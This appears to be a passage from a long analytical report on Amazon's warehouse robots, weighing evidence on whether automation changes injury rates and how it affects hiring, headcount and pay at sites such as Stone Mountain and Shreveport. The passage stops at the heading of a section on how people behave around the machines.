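Pickers who no longer push loaded carts or climb ladders have fewer chances to fall, hit something or hurt their backs moving heavy loads. Amazon's robots also lift parcels and move the heavy carts that employees used to push. These changes should reduce the accidents most likely to keep someone off work.

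More repetition increases the risk of strains. In 2020, Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, obtained internal Amazon records and reported that workers had to grab and scan about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones, according to Carrier Management (2020). If every reach carried the same risk of a strain, working at 400 items an hour would cause four times as many strains as working at 100. A robotic station would have to cut the risk per reach by 75% to cancel that increase.

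Walking also gives the arms and shoulders some rest between picks. Workers at a station get that rest mainly in the pauses between pods, and better software shortens those pauses.

Some of Amazon's design changes make each reach safer. In its safety report for 2024, Amazon describes workstations with adjustable heights and a system called ErgoPick that keeps picks between mid-thigh and shoulder height. Sequoia brings containers to a similar height, so workers don't have to squat or reach above their heads. These changes remove the most awkward movements, but workers still repeat the same motions. Strains and sprains made up about 57% of Amazon's recorded injuries in 2024.

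### The 141 Amazon centres

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) is the most detailed study of robots and warehouse injuries. It uses yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than traditional centres.

The effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind was to begin with. The table applies the two percentages to a site with invented starting rates.

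| | Before robots | With robots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries per 100 workers | 4.0 | 2.4 | −40% |
| Non-severe injuries per 100 workers | 3.0 | 5.3 | +77% |
| All recorded injuries | 7.0 | 7.7 | +10% |

If S is the severe rate beforehand and N the non-severe rate, the total rises when:

0.77N > 0.40S, or N / S > 0.52

Total injuries would therefore fall at a site that starts with fewer than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones, and rise at any other site.

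Judging by the Strategic Organizing Center's figures, Amazon was probably above this threshold. In 2020, its American sites recorded 1.5 non-severe injuries for each severe one. That average includes robotic sites, and by the study's percentages, robots nearly triple the ratio (1.77 / 0.60 = 2.95). If every site had been robotic, the ratio without robots would have been about 0.51, almost exactly at the threshold. Many sites were not robotic, so the ratio without robots was probably higher than that, and total injuries per hour worked probably rose with robots.

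Counting only severe injuries would miss a large part of the harm, because "non-severe" injuries can still lead to months of restricted work. In 2024, injured Amazon workers spent 1.69 million days on lighter duties. Some of them had been off work first, but even averaged over all lost-time and light-duty cases, this is 46 days per case. The average lost-time case involved about 28 days away from work.

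### Why busy weeks are informative

Burtch and colleagues also tested whether the faster pace at robotic sites explained the increase in non-severe injuries. They looked at busy periods such as Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. People work longer hours in those weeks and have more accidents of every kind, so injury counts alone would not show whether the pace was responsible.

The researchers therefore used a triple-difference design, which simultaneously compares busy periods with normal ones, robotic sites with traditional ones, and injuries from physical stress (strains and sprains) with other injuries (cuts, fractures and bruises). The invented monthly counts below illustrate the method.

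| | Normal month | Busy month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic sites, strains and sprains | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| Robotic sites, other injuries | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Traditional sites, strains and sprains | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Traditional sites, other injuries | 20 | 23 | 3 |

Strains and sprains increase by ten more than other injuries at the robotic sites, and by three more at the traditional sites. The difference of seven excludes most of the effect of longer hours, because longer hours by themselves should raise both kinds of injury at a site.

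In the records, strains and sprains increased more at robotic sites than at other sites during busy periods. This is fairly good evidence that pace matters, because a newer building or better lighting would not obviously cause extra strains only in those weeks. Staffing differences are harder to rule out. If robotic sites hired more newcomers for the peak, and newcomers were especially prone to strains, the result would look the same.

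Workers' accounts also suggest that pace contributes to injuries. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* describes the researchers' analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than work at an older site. They also described pick rates two to three times as high in some cases, and a routine so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". These accounts fit the injury figures, because someone can find a shift less tiring overall and still strain a shoulder by repeating one movement.

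### What the 40% and 77% leave open

Burtch and colleagues present both percentages as associations, because Amazon chose which centres had robots. Those centres may also have had different goods, managers and quotas. Whether an injury comes from the robot or the accompanying quota makes little difference to a worker, but it matters to a company that wants to buy the robots without copying the quota.

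How managers deal with injured workers could also explain part of the result. If robotic sites found light work for more injured people, some strains that would have sent a person home would be recorded as non-severe, even if the accidents were the same. In the first invented example, severe injuries fall by 1.6 per 100 workers. If all of those became light-duty cases, the non-severe rate would rise to 4.6, and only the remaining 0.7 of the increase would be additional injuries. Relabelling would explain the peak-season result less easily, because that result compares strains with cuts and bruises.

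Employers also fill in the logs themselves, so any injuries they don't record are missing from the study. Its data end in 2020, before Amazon introduced Sequoia or Vulcan. Vulcan works mostly on the highest and lowest parts of a pod, where reaching is hardest, so it may affect strains quite differently from a robot that only delivers the pod.

### Why earlier reports found more serious injuries

Reveal analysed more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher at those with robots, according to Engadget. At one centre south of Seattle, the rate reached 22 per 100 workers in 2019. The Strategic Organizing Center found a similar gap for 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54% more than at the others, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*.

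Both counted an injury as "serious" if it led to missed days or restricted work. That category includes the injuries that fell in the later study and most of those that rose, so robotic sites can have a higher rate of serious injuries and a lower rate of severe ones.

However, the definition does not explain the size of the gap. In the invented example, even if all the non-severe injuries led to light duty, serious injuries would rise by only 10%. The study's percentages would produce a 50% rise only if light-duty cases had outnumbered lost-time cases by more than three to one before the robots arrived. In 2020, after Amazon had used robots for years, its company-wide ratio was only about 1.25 to one.

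The rest of the gap may come from the choice of sites. Robotic and non-robotic warehouses can also differ in the weight of the goods, the staff's experience and the quotas, and a simple comparison doesn't separate these differences from the effect of the robots. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) rightly calls Reveal's numbers correlational. The study of 141 centres partly shares this weakness, but it covers only fulfilment centres and does more to separate the effect of pace.

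Amazon disputed Reveal's use of "serious" and said its injury numbers were high because it gave people generous time to recover. That could help explain why Amazon's rate is higher than another company's, but it would explain a gap between Amazon's robotic and non-robotic sites only if the robotic sites gave people more time.

### Amazon's own comparison

Amazon, however, reports fewer injuries at its robotic sites than at its non-robotic ones. In 2022, the robotic sites had 15% fewer recorded injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries per hour worked, according to GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient*. For 2023, the company reported 8.5% fewer injuries at robotic sites.

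The lower lost-time rate is in the same direction as Burtch and colleagues' result, though the difference is smaller. The lower total is not consistent with their results, because with their percentages, a 15% lower total would require about four severe injuries for every non-severe one at the sites without robots. Amazon's American sites as a whole had about three non-severe injuries for every severe one in 2022.

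Amazon may have made its robotic stations safer after 2020. Its non-robotic group could also include buildings with heavier goods, which would make the robotic sites look safer. GeekWire notes that Amazon did not disclose how many sites of each type it compared, so outsiders can't easily check. The gap also fell from 15% to 8.5% in a year, so the comparison is not very stable.

### Has Amazon become safer?

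Amazon reports that recorded injuries per hour worked fell by 43% across its global network over the six years to 2025, and lost-time injuries by 70%. For American warehousing, it reports falls of 39% and 79%. The union coalition reports a much smaller fall in the United States, of about 10% in injuries per 100 full-time workers from 2020 to 2024.

| Year | Lost-time | Light-duty | Other | Total |
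|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the starting year. Amazon starts in 2019. The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) reports that Amazon's injury rate fell by nearly 27% in 2020, which implies a 2019 rate of about 9.0. A fall from 9.0 to 6.0 is a third, close to the 34% that Amazon reported worldwide for the five years to 2024. The coalition starts in 2020, after the largest drop. One reason to start there is that Amazon announced in 2021 that it would halve its rate by 2025.

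Amazon almost certainly missed that goal, which meant halving the rate from 6.6 to 3.3. In 2025 its recordable rates fell by 16% in American warehousing and 19% in delivery, which would leave the combined rate at about 5.

The table also shows that lost-time injuries fell by more than half between 2020 and 2024, while light-duty injuries rose by about a third. The study of robots found a similar pattern, but the table covers every type of Amazon site and cannot show the cause. Robots may have contributed, and so may a policy of moving injured people to lighter work instead of sending them home.

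In 2025, the lost-time rate in American warehousing was flat, while the rate for all recorded injuries fell by 16%, so the whole improvement came from non-severe injuries. If the coalition's 2024 warehouse figures changed in the same way, the non-severe rate would fall from 5.2 to about 4.2. Light-duty injuries had already fallen slightly in 2023 and 2024, so this would speed up that decline. American employers as a whole also reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026).

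### Compared with whom?

The Strategic Organizing Center objects to Amazon comparing its injury rate with the government's average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees (5.4 injuries per 100 workers) instead of the average for all warehouses (4.8). Amazon employs 79% of the people in those large warehouses, so their average mostly reflects its own rate. If Amazon's rate were 6 and everyone else's 3, the average would be 5.4, and Amazon would look only 12% worse than average even though its rate was double that of the others.

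Leaving Amazon out of the benchmark gives a clearer comparison. In 2024, Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recorded injuries per 100 workers, against 3.7 at other companies' warehouses. For serious injuries, the coalition's preferred measure, the rates were 5.9 and 3.0.

Amazon's higher total comes entirely from light-duty injuries. Its lost-time rate was 1.0, lower than the rate of about 1.4 elsewhere. The Nation (2024) cites a similar analysis by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, which put the light-duty rate at 5.1 at Amazon and 1.6 at other warehouses.

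By the definitions in the study of robots, Amazon has fewer severe injuries than its competitors but more than twice as many non-severe ones. Some of that difference probably reflects Amazon's greater readiness to offer injured workers light duty, but this doesn't explain why its total is 66% higher than theirs.

The other warehouses may still be an imperfect comparison, because many of them handle cartons and pallets rather than single items. The Nation also compares Amazon with two other large employers of American warehouse workers, Walmart and TJX, the owner of T.J. Maxx. In 2023, Amazon's injury rate was over 50% higher than TJX's and nearly three times Walmart's.

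### The Senate investigation and the pace of work

In December 2024, after an 18-month investigation, the Senate HELP Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report on injuries at Amazon. The committee found that from 2017 to 2023 the company's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as others in the warehouse industry, and it blamed the pace of work. Its interim report in July had covered busy periods. One worker told the committee that a delivery station received 120,000 packages a day at the peak instead of the usual 60,000. Amazon also required people to work longer and extra shifts.

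The coalition's weekly counts for 2024 have the same peaks. In the week of Prime Day, Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries, up by about a third from 770 the week before. The highest count of the year, 1,043, came in the week of Cyber Monday. Longer hours would explain part of these increases, but the committee reviewed internal documents in which the weekly injury rate, which accounts for hours worked, also peaked at these times. Understaffing may have contributed, since Amazon filled only 71% of its hiring needs for Prime Day in 2021.

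The closest thing to an experiment on pace came during the pandemic. In March 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining people for working too slowly, and in October it brought the work rate back in a revised form. Its injury rate fell by nearly 27% in 2020, then rose by 19% in 2021. The fall and later rise together are stronger evidence that pace affects injuries than the fall alone. But the pandemic also changed the layout of the work, the number of new staff and probably people's willingness to see a nurse about minor injuries, so the lower pressure can't explain the whole 27% fall.

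According to the Strategic Organizing Center's summary of the Senate findings, an internal Amazon team linked the pace of work to injuries and recommended easing production pressure, but executives rejected most of its proposals because they did not want to slow the work down. Amazon called the Senate report "wrong on the facts" and said it relied on selective, outdated information. It also said that a second internal team had reviewed the study and judged its findings invalid.

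That dispute is hard to settle from outside the company, but the triple-difference result, which comes from independent researchers, also points to pace. *Pain Points* (2023), a survey of Amazon workers by the Center for Urban Economic Development, reports that 53% of those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time had been injured, a higher rate than among other respondents. This is weaker evidence, because people may feel more pressure when they are already in pain, and injured workers may have been more inclined to answer.

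The committee also alleged that Amazon leaves injuries out of its official records. It said the company avoided referring workers to outside doctors, which could keep injuries off the log because those treated only with first aid don't have to be recorded. It also said an internal Amazon injury rate included injuries the company had not reported to OSHA. If this is true, every rate above is too low. The comparison between robotic and traditional sites would be less affected, unless the practice was more common at one type of site.

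### Ergonomics enforcement

In 2015, OSHA sent Amazon a letter about ergonomic risks from repetitive work at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey. The US has no federal standard for repetitive work, so OSHA has to argue case by case that an employer failed in its general duty to keep a workplace free of serious hazards.

OSHA (2023) describes a later inspection that found tasks likely to cause musculoskeletal disorders, which include strains and sprains. The agency proposed a penalty of $15,625, the maximum at the time for one serious violation. It also wrote to Amazon about failures in medical care for injured employees, a problem it had found that year at sites in Florida and New York.

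In December 2024, the Department of Labor and Amazon settled the federal ergonomics cases with an agreement covering the company's sites nationwide. The penalty was $145,000, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about injuries involving robots. That is less than $4 for each injury Amazon recorded in 2024, so any effect on safety has to come from the changes Amazon agreed to make to workstations and procedures. The settlement did not set a maximum pick rate.

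States have since become more active. In October 2026, a coalition of unions and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate safety violations at Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). Workers at one New York warehouse have won a state investigation, Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports, though an investigation is not yet a finding that Amazon broke the law.

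### Rotation and rest

Greenwood and his colleagues recommend careful job design, rotation between tasks and realistic targets. They did not test any of these measures, and no one else seems to have done so in a published study of injuries at robotic warehouses.

Amazon piloted an extra rest break and rotation to other jobs during the day, both of which OSHA had recommended, but did not adopt them widely, according to *Amazon warehouses robots higher injury rates report reveal*, a news article on Reveal's findings. No injury rates from those pilots appear to be public.

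Rotation divides the same number of reaches among more people, so it helps if the risk of injury grows faster than the number of repetitions. Suppose one worker picks all day and another does a job that puts no strain on the shoulder. If they swap at midday, each does half the picking. If the risk is proportional to the number of picks, their combined risk is unchanged. If it grows with the square of the number of picks, each worker has a quarter of the original risk, and the total is halved.

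The second job must also use different muscles. A picker takes items from a pod and a stower puts them into one, so swapping those two jobs would give the shoulder little rest. Robots can leave a site with few suitable alternatives. *The role of robotization in work design*, a comparison of eight warehouses, found that all of them automated whatever the technology could do efficiently, which sometimes gave people jobs made up of leftover tasks. Only two involved employees in the process.

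An extra break is sure to give pickers relief, but five more minutes of rest an hour would reduce their output by about 8%, or less if rested people work faster. The break does little good if the quota isn't lowered to allow for it, because pickers then have to work faster for the rest of the shift.

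## Jobs, hiring and wages

Automation reduces the labour each order needs, but a warehouse can still employ as many people as before if it ships enough extra orders. Amazon executives have hoped for roughly this in the United States, where they expected sales to double by 2033 without a larger workforce. So far the company has added both people and robots, while American warehouse employment as a whole has fallen slightly since 2025.

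### Orders, hours and headcount

The number of people a warehouse employs depends on three quantities:

workers = orders × labour hours per order / hours per worker

The table applies this to an invented site where everyone works 40 hours a week.

| | Orders a week | Labour per order | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400,000 | 6 minutes | 1,000 |
| Orders double, labour per order halves | 800,000 | 3 minutes | 1,000 |
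| Orders rise by half, labour per order halves | 600,000 | 3 minutes | 750 |
| Orders rise by half, no automation | 600,000 | 6 minutes | 1,500 |

If orders double while labour per order halves, employment stays flat. If orders rise by only half, a site that started with 1,000 workers ends up with 250 fewer. Its owner could also say that automation avoided 750 hires, because a manual site would have needed 1,500 people for the same orders.

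If faster picking cuts labour per order by 30%, as in the earlier example, orders must grow by 43% to bring employment back to its earlier level. At 10% growth a year, that takes almost four years, and the site employs fewer people in the meantime.

Headcount can also rise without an increase in the amount of work. If the average week at the invented site fell from 40 hours to 30, the original 40,000 hours of work would require 1,333 people instead of 1,000. This matters at Amazon, where many warehouse employees work part-time.

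### Who is affected when a site needs fewer people

Layoffs take jobs from current workers. With attrition, the employer doesn't replace people who quit, so the remaining workers keep their jobs but applicants find fewer openings. A growing company can also hire fewer people than it otherwise would without its headcount ever falling.

A site can also keep its staff and change what they do. At Amazon's fulfilment centre in Wilmington, Delaware, robots sort about 80% of packages, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. The site usually opens its manual sorting stations only in busy periods, when the robotic arms reach their limit. The site manager said employees now focus on checking quality and keeping the robots running. But some year-round sorting work has apparently become seasonal, which a headcount taken in December would not show.

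### Amazon's plan to avoid hiring

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, by apicciano, reproduces an October 2025 New York Times article about internal Amazon strategy documents. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item Amazon picks, packs and delivers.

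In 2024, executives told Amazon's board they hoped robots would let the company avoid adding to its US workforce, although they expected it to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would avoid more than 600,000 hires, a larger but less firm figure than the shorter-term one. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations, which is not the same as removing 75% of jobs.

The team expected savings of $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027, nearly all of which could be labour costs. If the 160,000 avoided hires built up evenly over the three years, they would add up to 240,000 years of work, and the saving would be about $52,500 per year of work. WHYY reports that Amazon values average pay and benefits in its fulfilment and operations jobs at $29 an hour, which comes to about $52,000 for 1,800 hours. The plan would cost a little under $10 billion, so the net gain by 2027 would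 be much smaller unless the $12.6 billion already allows for that cost.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*, a spokeswoman said they did not represent its overall hiring strategy "now or moving forward". She added that Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. The company would not say how many of those jobs were permanent, and a company can hire many seasonal workers while keeping its workforce flat over the year.

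Udit Madan, who leads Amazon's worldwide operations, said that Amazon has a history of spending the savings from automation on new jobs, such as those at rural delivery depots. Those jobs could offset some of the hires that automation avoids.

Karen Weise, who reported the story, said in Central Florida Public Media's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025) that some of the documents were presentations to the board. The directors encouraged the team to do more, which makes the documents harder to dismiss as one team's opinion. In November 2026, Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, summarised an interview with an Amazon vice-president in similar terms, saying that automation might reduce future hiring but people would always be crucial.

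### The baseline behind the 600,000

The number of avoided hires depends on how many people Amazon would have needed without the robots. The company had almost 1.2 million US employees in 2025. If each item still took as much labour in 2033, selling twice as many would require another 1.2 million people, about twice the figure in the article. The baseline therefore seems to be based on labour per item falling by about 25% even without the new robots. If the baseline covers only the roughly 820,000 people at warehouses and delivery sites, the assumed fall is about 13%.

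The baseline may also assume that sales would double even without robots. Weise noted that people buy more when Amazon ships faster, and robots help it do that. Without them, sales might not double, and in that case some of the 600,000 jobs would never have existed.

The forecast could also be wrong in a way that hurts current workers. If labour per item halves but sales rise by only 50%, Amazon would need about 900,000 US employees, 300,000 fewer than in 2025, and would have to shrink its workforce through attrition or layoffs. It might install fewer robots if sales were disappointing, but it could not easily return those it had already bought.

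### Stone Mountain and Shreveport

Amazon is converting a five-year-old warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, to use more automation. The warehouse had about 4,000 workers in 2025. An internal analysis projected that it would process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees. If hours per worker stayed the same, labour per item would fall by up to 36%. Amazon would need up to 1,600 fewer people than at a manual site handling the same volume, through about 400 avoided hires and up to 1,200 existing jobs removed.

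Amazon planned no layoffs at Stone Mountain and intended to shrink the workforce through attrition. At the 16% annual turnover rate of German warehousing, a site would take two years to go from 4,000 people to 2,800. Stone Mountain could probably do it faster, because Amazon's turnover is twice the industry average, according to a National Employment Law Project estimate cited in Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

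Cutting jobs through attrition lets current staff stay but leaves fewer openings for new workers. The Times interviewed a man living near Stone Mountain who had passed Amazon's initial screening but had not seen a job listing at the warehouse for five months, even though he used a tool that refreshed the hiring page every ten seconds. Amazon's warehouse workers are about three times as likely as the typical American worker to be Black, so fewer openings could affect Black applicants disproportionately.

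The planners also expected Stone Mountain to rely more on temporary employees. Amazon said the final headcount could change and that some converted sites would employ more people than before.

At Shreveport, Amazon employed about a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have needed without automation, according to the documents. It expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. The site had 2,000 employees when the article appeared, and Amazon plans to employ 2,500. If those 2,500 do the work of 5,000, the site will have added 500 jobs even as automation avoided 2,500 hires.

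Amazon planned to copy the Shreveport design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027, starting with Virginia Beach. According to Gizmodo, Virginia's governor had announced about 1,000 full-time jobs for that fulfilment centre and an accompanying delivery station. Job figures like this one do not account for any work that moves from older buildings.

Tye Brady said in an interview that a warehouse with 1,000 workers would have at least as many after more robots arrived, according to Del Rey's *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (2025). He expected extra orders, exceptions and maintenance to create enough work. That can happen at a growing site, but Amazon's own projection for Stone Mountain contradicts it as a general rule. Church's *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* reports that the company's chief technologist refused to guarantee that all jobs would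 remain.

### Project Tetromino

Amazon's delivery stations are still mostly manual. Workers sort parcels, load them into bags and set them out for drivers. In August, Business Insider reported on Project Tetromino, an internal plan to automate the stations, according to GeekWire's *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026).

According to the leaked planning document, Amazon could spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028, then open five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030. The new stations could process packages 2.5 times as fast as current ones. One candidate technology comes from Boxbot, a Californian company whose conveyors and storage trays put packages in the right order for loading a van. Boxbot says its process is up to ten times as fast as manual methods.

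Amazon disputes the figures. A spokesman said the details were "inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans" and described Tetromino as an early-stage concept. Amazon dropped its Blue Jay robot even after announcing it publicly, so a pilot two years away is weak evidence about future jobs.

Even if the speed figure were right, its effect on labour would depend on what it measures. If the same staff processed 2.5 times as many packages, labour per package would fall by 60%. If only sorting and staging became 2.5 times as fast, and those tasks took 60% of a station's labour, labour per package would fall by 36%.

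The cost gives a rough idea of how much Amazon would need to save on labour. Spread over ten years at 8% interest, $103 million comes to about $15 million a year, or the pay and benefits of nearly 300 full-time workers. Later sites might cost less than the pilot, and faster deliveries could also be worth something, so the project would not have to cut that many jobs at every station.

### American warehouse jobs since 2025

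Official statistics classify a job by the main activity of the workplace, so jobs at an Amazon fulfilment centre count as transportation and warehousing, not retail (Wolf Street, *Where Are the Jobs?*, 2026). The narrower warehousing category also includes sites that store pallets for shops and factories.

Warehousing and storage had 1,839,200 employees in October 2026, seasonally adjusted, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage* (2026). The number fell by about 7,000 between June and July and then hardly changed.

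The fall over a full year was larger: warehouse employment in July 2026 was 34,700, or 1.9%, lower than a year earlier, according to the first estimate, reported in FreightWaves' *Miinor change in truck job numbers, bigger shift in warehouses*. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its July estimate by 3,900, so the decline may have been a little smaller. Its unadjusted figures showed year-on-year losses of 14,800 jobs in September 2025 and 55,000 in January 2026, so the decline seems to have slowed since the winter.

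FreightWaves reports losses of 16,000 jobs in September 2025 and 13,500 in October, which together account for most of the year's decline. Companies usually install robots one site at a time, so two sharp monthly drops look more like the result of weaker demand, closures or less seasonal hiring than of automation.

Automation could still have had a substantial effect. Assuming average hours did not change, if employment fell by 1.9% while warehouses handled 5% more orders, labour per order would have fallen by almost 7%. If orders also fell by 1.9%, labour per order would not have changed. The employment series is consistent with both cases, and it cannot show how many people a warehouse would have hired without robots.

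### Jobs and pay at robotic companies

Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, while the company was installing robots in large numbers, so robots had not already made most of its workers unnecessary. But online shopping also grew enormously in those years, and without the robots Amazon might have hired even more people, or it might have grown more slowly.

A Wall Street Journal analysis found that Amazon had fewer workers per facility in 2025 than at any time in the previous 16 years. Del Rey points out that part of the decline came from opening many small delivery sites. If a company with ten warehouses of 3,000 workers each opens 20 delivery stations with 150 workers each, its average falls from 3,000 to 1,100 workers per facility, even though it has added 3,000 jobs and removed none.

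Comparisons between sites avoid some of these problems. In Kowalski's study, the robotic sites did not have significantly fewer workers than the others. They were not significantly more productive either, so there was little reason to expect fewer jobs. With only 16 sites, the study could also have missed a fairly large difference.

The survey by MIT and Mecalux drew much attention for its finding that automation expands the workforce. But companies that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots, and they would probably have hired people anyway. Automated firms can also win orders from competitors, so more jobs at those firms do not necessarily mean more jobs in the industry.

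The evidence on pay is weaker still. In publicising its survey of warehouse workers, Exotec claimed that nearly half receive raises because of automation. But workers who got a raise can't easily tell whether they would have had one without the robots. Amazon's fulfilment and operations jobs paid an average of $22 an hour when WHYY visited Wilmington. That average covers both robotic and manual sites, so it does not show whether robots raised or lowered pay.

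Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who studies automation, told the Times that once Amazon's methods became profitable, other companies would adopt them. If the plans worked, he said, Amazon would become "a net job destroyer". Andy Jassy has been milder in public, telling CNBC that automation would leave fewer people in some jobs and create others, according to Quartz.

### How many technician jobs?

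Amazon's main example of the new jobs is Shreveport, which it says needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. That increase does not add many jobs because the group is small. Shreveport has more than 160 robotics technicians, about 8% of its 2,000 employees, according to the Times article that apicciano reproduced.

If those 160 technicians include the 30% increase, a conventional site would have had about 123, so the robots added 37 technician jobs. If the site employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation, it also avoided about 670 hires, or 18 for each extra technician. Reliability and engineering include other jobs, so the number of skilled roles added is probably higher than 37, but it would have to be many times higher to make up for the avoided hires.

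Technician jobs at Shreveport start at $24.45 an hour, 25% more than the $19.50 for regular hourly workers. But 37 extra technicians among 2,000 employees would raise average starting pay at the site by only about nine cents an hour.

Few pickers can move into these roles. Even if all 160 technicians had started as ordinary workers at Shreveport, there would be more than 11 other employees for each technician. Once the jobs are filled, openings appear mainly when technicians leave. If a fifth left each year, there would be 32 openings for the other 1,840 employees, enough for fewer than 2% of them.

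Almost 5,000 people went through Amazon's mechatronics apprenticeship, which trains people to maintain automated machinery, between 2019 and late 2025. That cumulative total equals about 0.4% of its US workforce in 2025. The total does not show how many had been pickers or how many went on to become technicians.

Del Rey reports that Amazon has committed $2.5 billion to a much larger education programme to help prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work. The programme isn't primarily a route from picking to maintenance. The commitment is at most $50 a person, which could pay for a short online course but not an apprenticeship.

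Technician jobs may also help Amazon's public image, regardless of how many there are. Employees working on the Stone Mountain conversion discussed how to "control the narrative" in Georgia by emphasising new technician jobs. Amazon said that local officials knew about the conversion.

### Tracy, California

The strongest example supporting Amazon's position is its warehouse in Tracy, which Business Insider visited for a report in September 2026. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the warehouse has hundreds of robots and more than 3,000 employees, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023. Amazon attributes the growth to higher demand.

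The comparison starts when the Tracy warehouse was new, and new warehouses normally take on staff as they fill up. Amazon says its newer, more automated centres are about 25% more productive. If that applied to Tracy, an older type of site would need 3,750 people for the same work. Tracy could therefore have added 2,000 jobs and still needed 750 fewer people than an older site.

The changes inside the warehouse are better evidence about tasks than about total employment. The warehouse manager said that one Robin robotic arm sorts about as much as two to seven people did by hand. Employees now watch the robots, clear stoppages and check that goods are in the right place, and some have gone on to technical training. People still load the trailers, although Amazon is looking for ways to automate that too.

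Watching a robot may or may not take more skill than sorting parcels, depending on whether the worker diagnoses faults or mostly picks up what the robot drops. A warehouse can employ higher-paid technicians while everyone else has narrower jobs, like those Kowalski found at robotic sites.

### Ocado in Britain

At Ocado's British grocery business, automation nearly offset the effect of growth on labour hours in the first half of 2026. Orders rose 13% and items handled per labour hour rose 11%. If the number of items per order stayed the same, total labour hours rose by just under 2%, compared with 13% without the productivity gain.

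The estimate measures labour hours rather than headcount, so Ocado could have hired more people or given its existing staff longer shifts. The increase also depended on strong demand. With the same productivity gain but only 5% more orders, labour hours would have fallen by about 5%.

In June 2026, at its warehouse in Dartford, near London, Amazon announced a €10 billion investment in its European fulfilment network, according to Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*. The size of the investment alone doesn't show how many people Amazon will hire, because new buildings would add jobs if they served new orders, while robots in existing buildings would reduce the labour each order needs.

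## What researchers propose to study next, and how

Researchers used to ask mainly how to lay out a warehouse, store its goods and process its orders. They now also ask how people behave when they work alongside machines, and how bored or tired the work makes them. To answer these questions, researchers need long studies of real workers, which are rare because they require a company's cooperation.

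### From picking routes to boredom

Much warehouse research comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Davarzani and Norrman (2015), in *Toward a relevant agenda for warehousing research*, reviewed the literature and then interviewed 15 warehouse managers and senior consultants so that their agenda would also be useful in practice. De Koster, Johnson and Roy (2017), in *Warehouse design and management*, ranked the warehouse papers published in one leading journal since 1997 by citations per year. Most of the top 16 covered topics such as picking routes, storage and order batching (collecting several orders together). Only two covered human factors, though one of them ranked first.

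Boysen and colleagues set similar priorities in their survey of e-commerce warehousing. They called for research on machines suited to small, urgent orders and on ways of organising the work, such as mixing products on the shelves, updating the list of orders during a shift and dividing the floor into zones. Azadeh, de Koster and Roy (2019), in *Robotized and automated warehouse systems*, wrote that researchers had hardly studied many of the robotic systems that companies were already using. They argued that planners would have to revisit almost every basic method, from layout to matching pickers with orders, and would need new models of how several systems work together.

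By 2026 the emphasis had changed to warehouses that serve workers and the environment as well as efficiency, the subject of a special issue of the same journal. In their introduction to the issue, *Warehousing 5.0 for the Future of the Logistics Industry*, Sgarbossa, Grosse and colleagues (2026) call for research on robots that adapt to people, responsible AI, the reuse of goods and materials, and models that combine these concerns. The contents list in EURO's *International Journal of Production Research, Volume 64, Issue 5* (2026) includes papers on boredom, fatigue, well-being and mental load, as well as a research agenda on breakdowns in highly automated warehouses.

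This special issue probably exaggerates the shift, because special issues attract papers on their chosen theme. Researchers have added newer questions without dropping the old ones. *50 years of warehousing research* (Boysen and de Koster, 2025) still sets out its agenda from the viewpoint of operations research. In *When warehouses dream*, ten logistics experts weighted the criteria for judging a warehouse, and they gave space use (0.122) and labour productivity (0.112) about the same weight as employee safety (0.110).

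### How people behave around the machines

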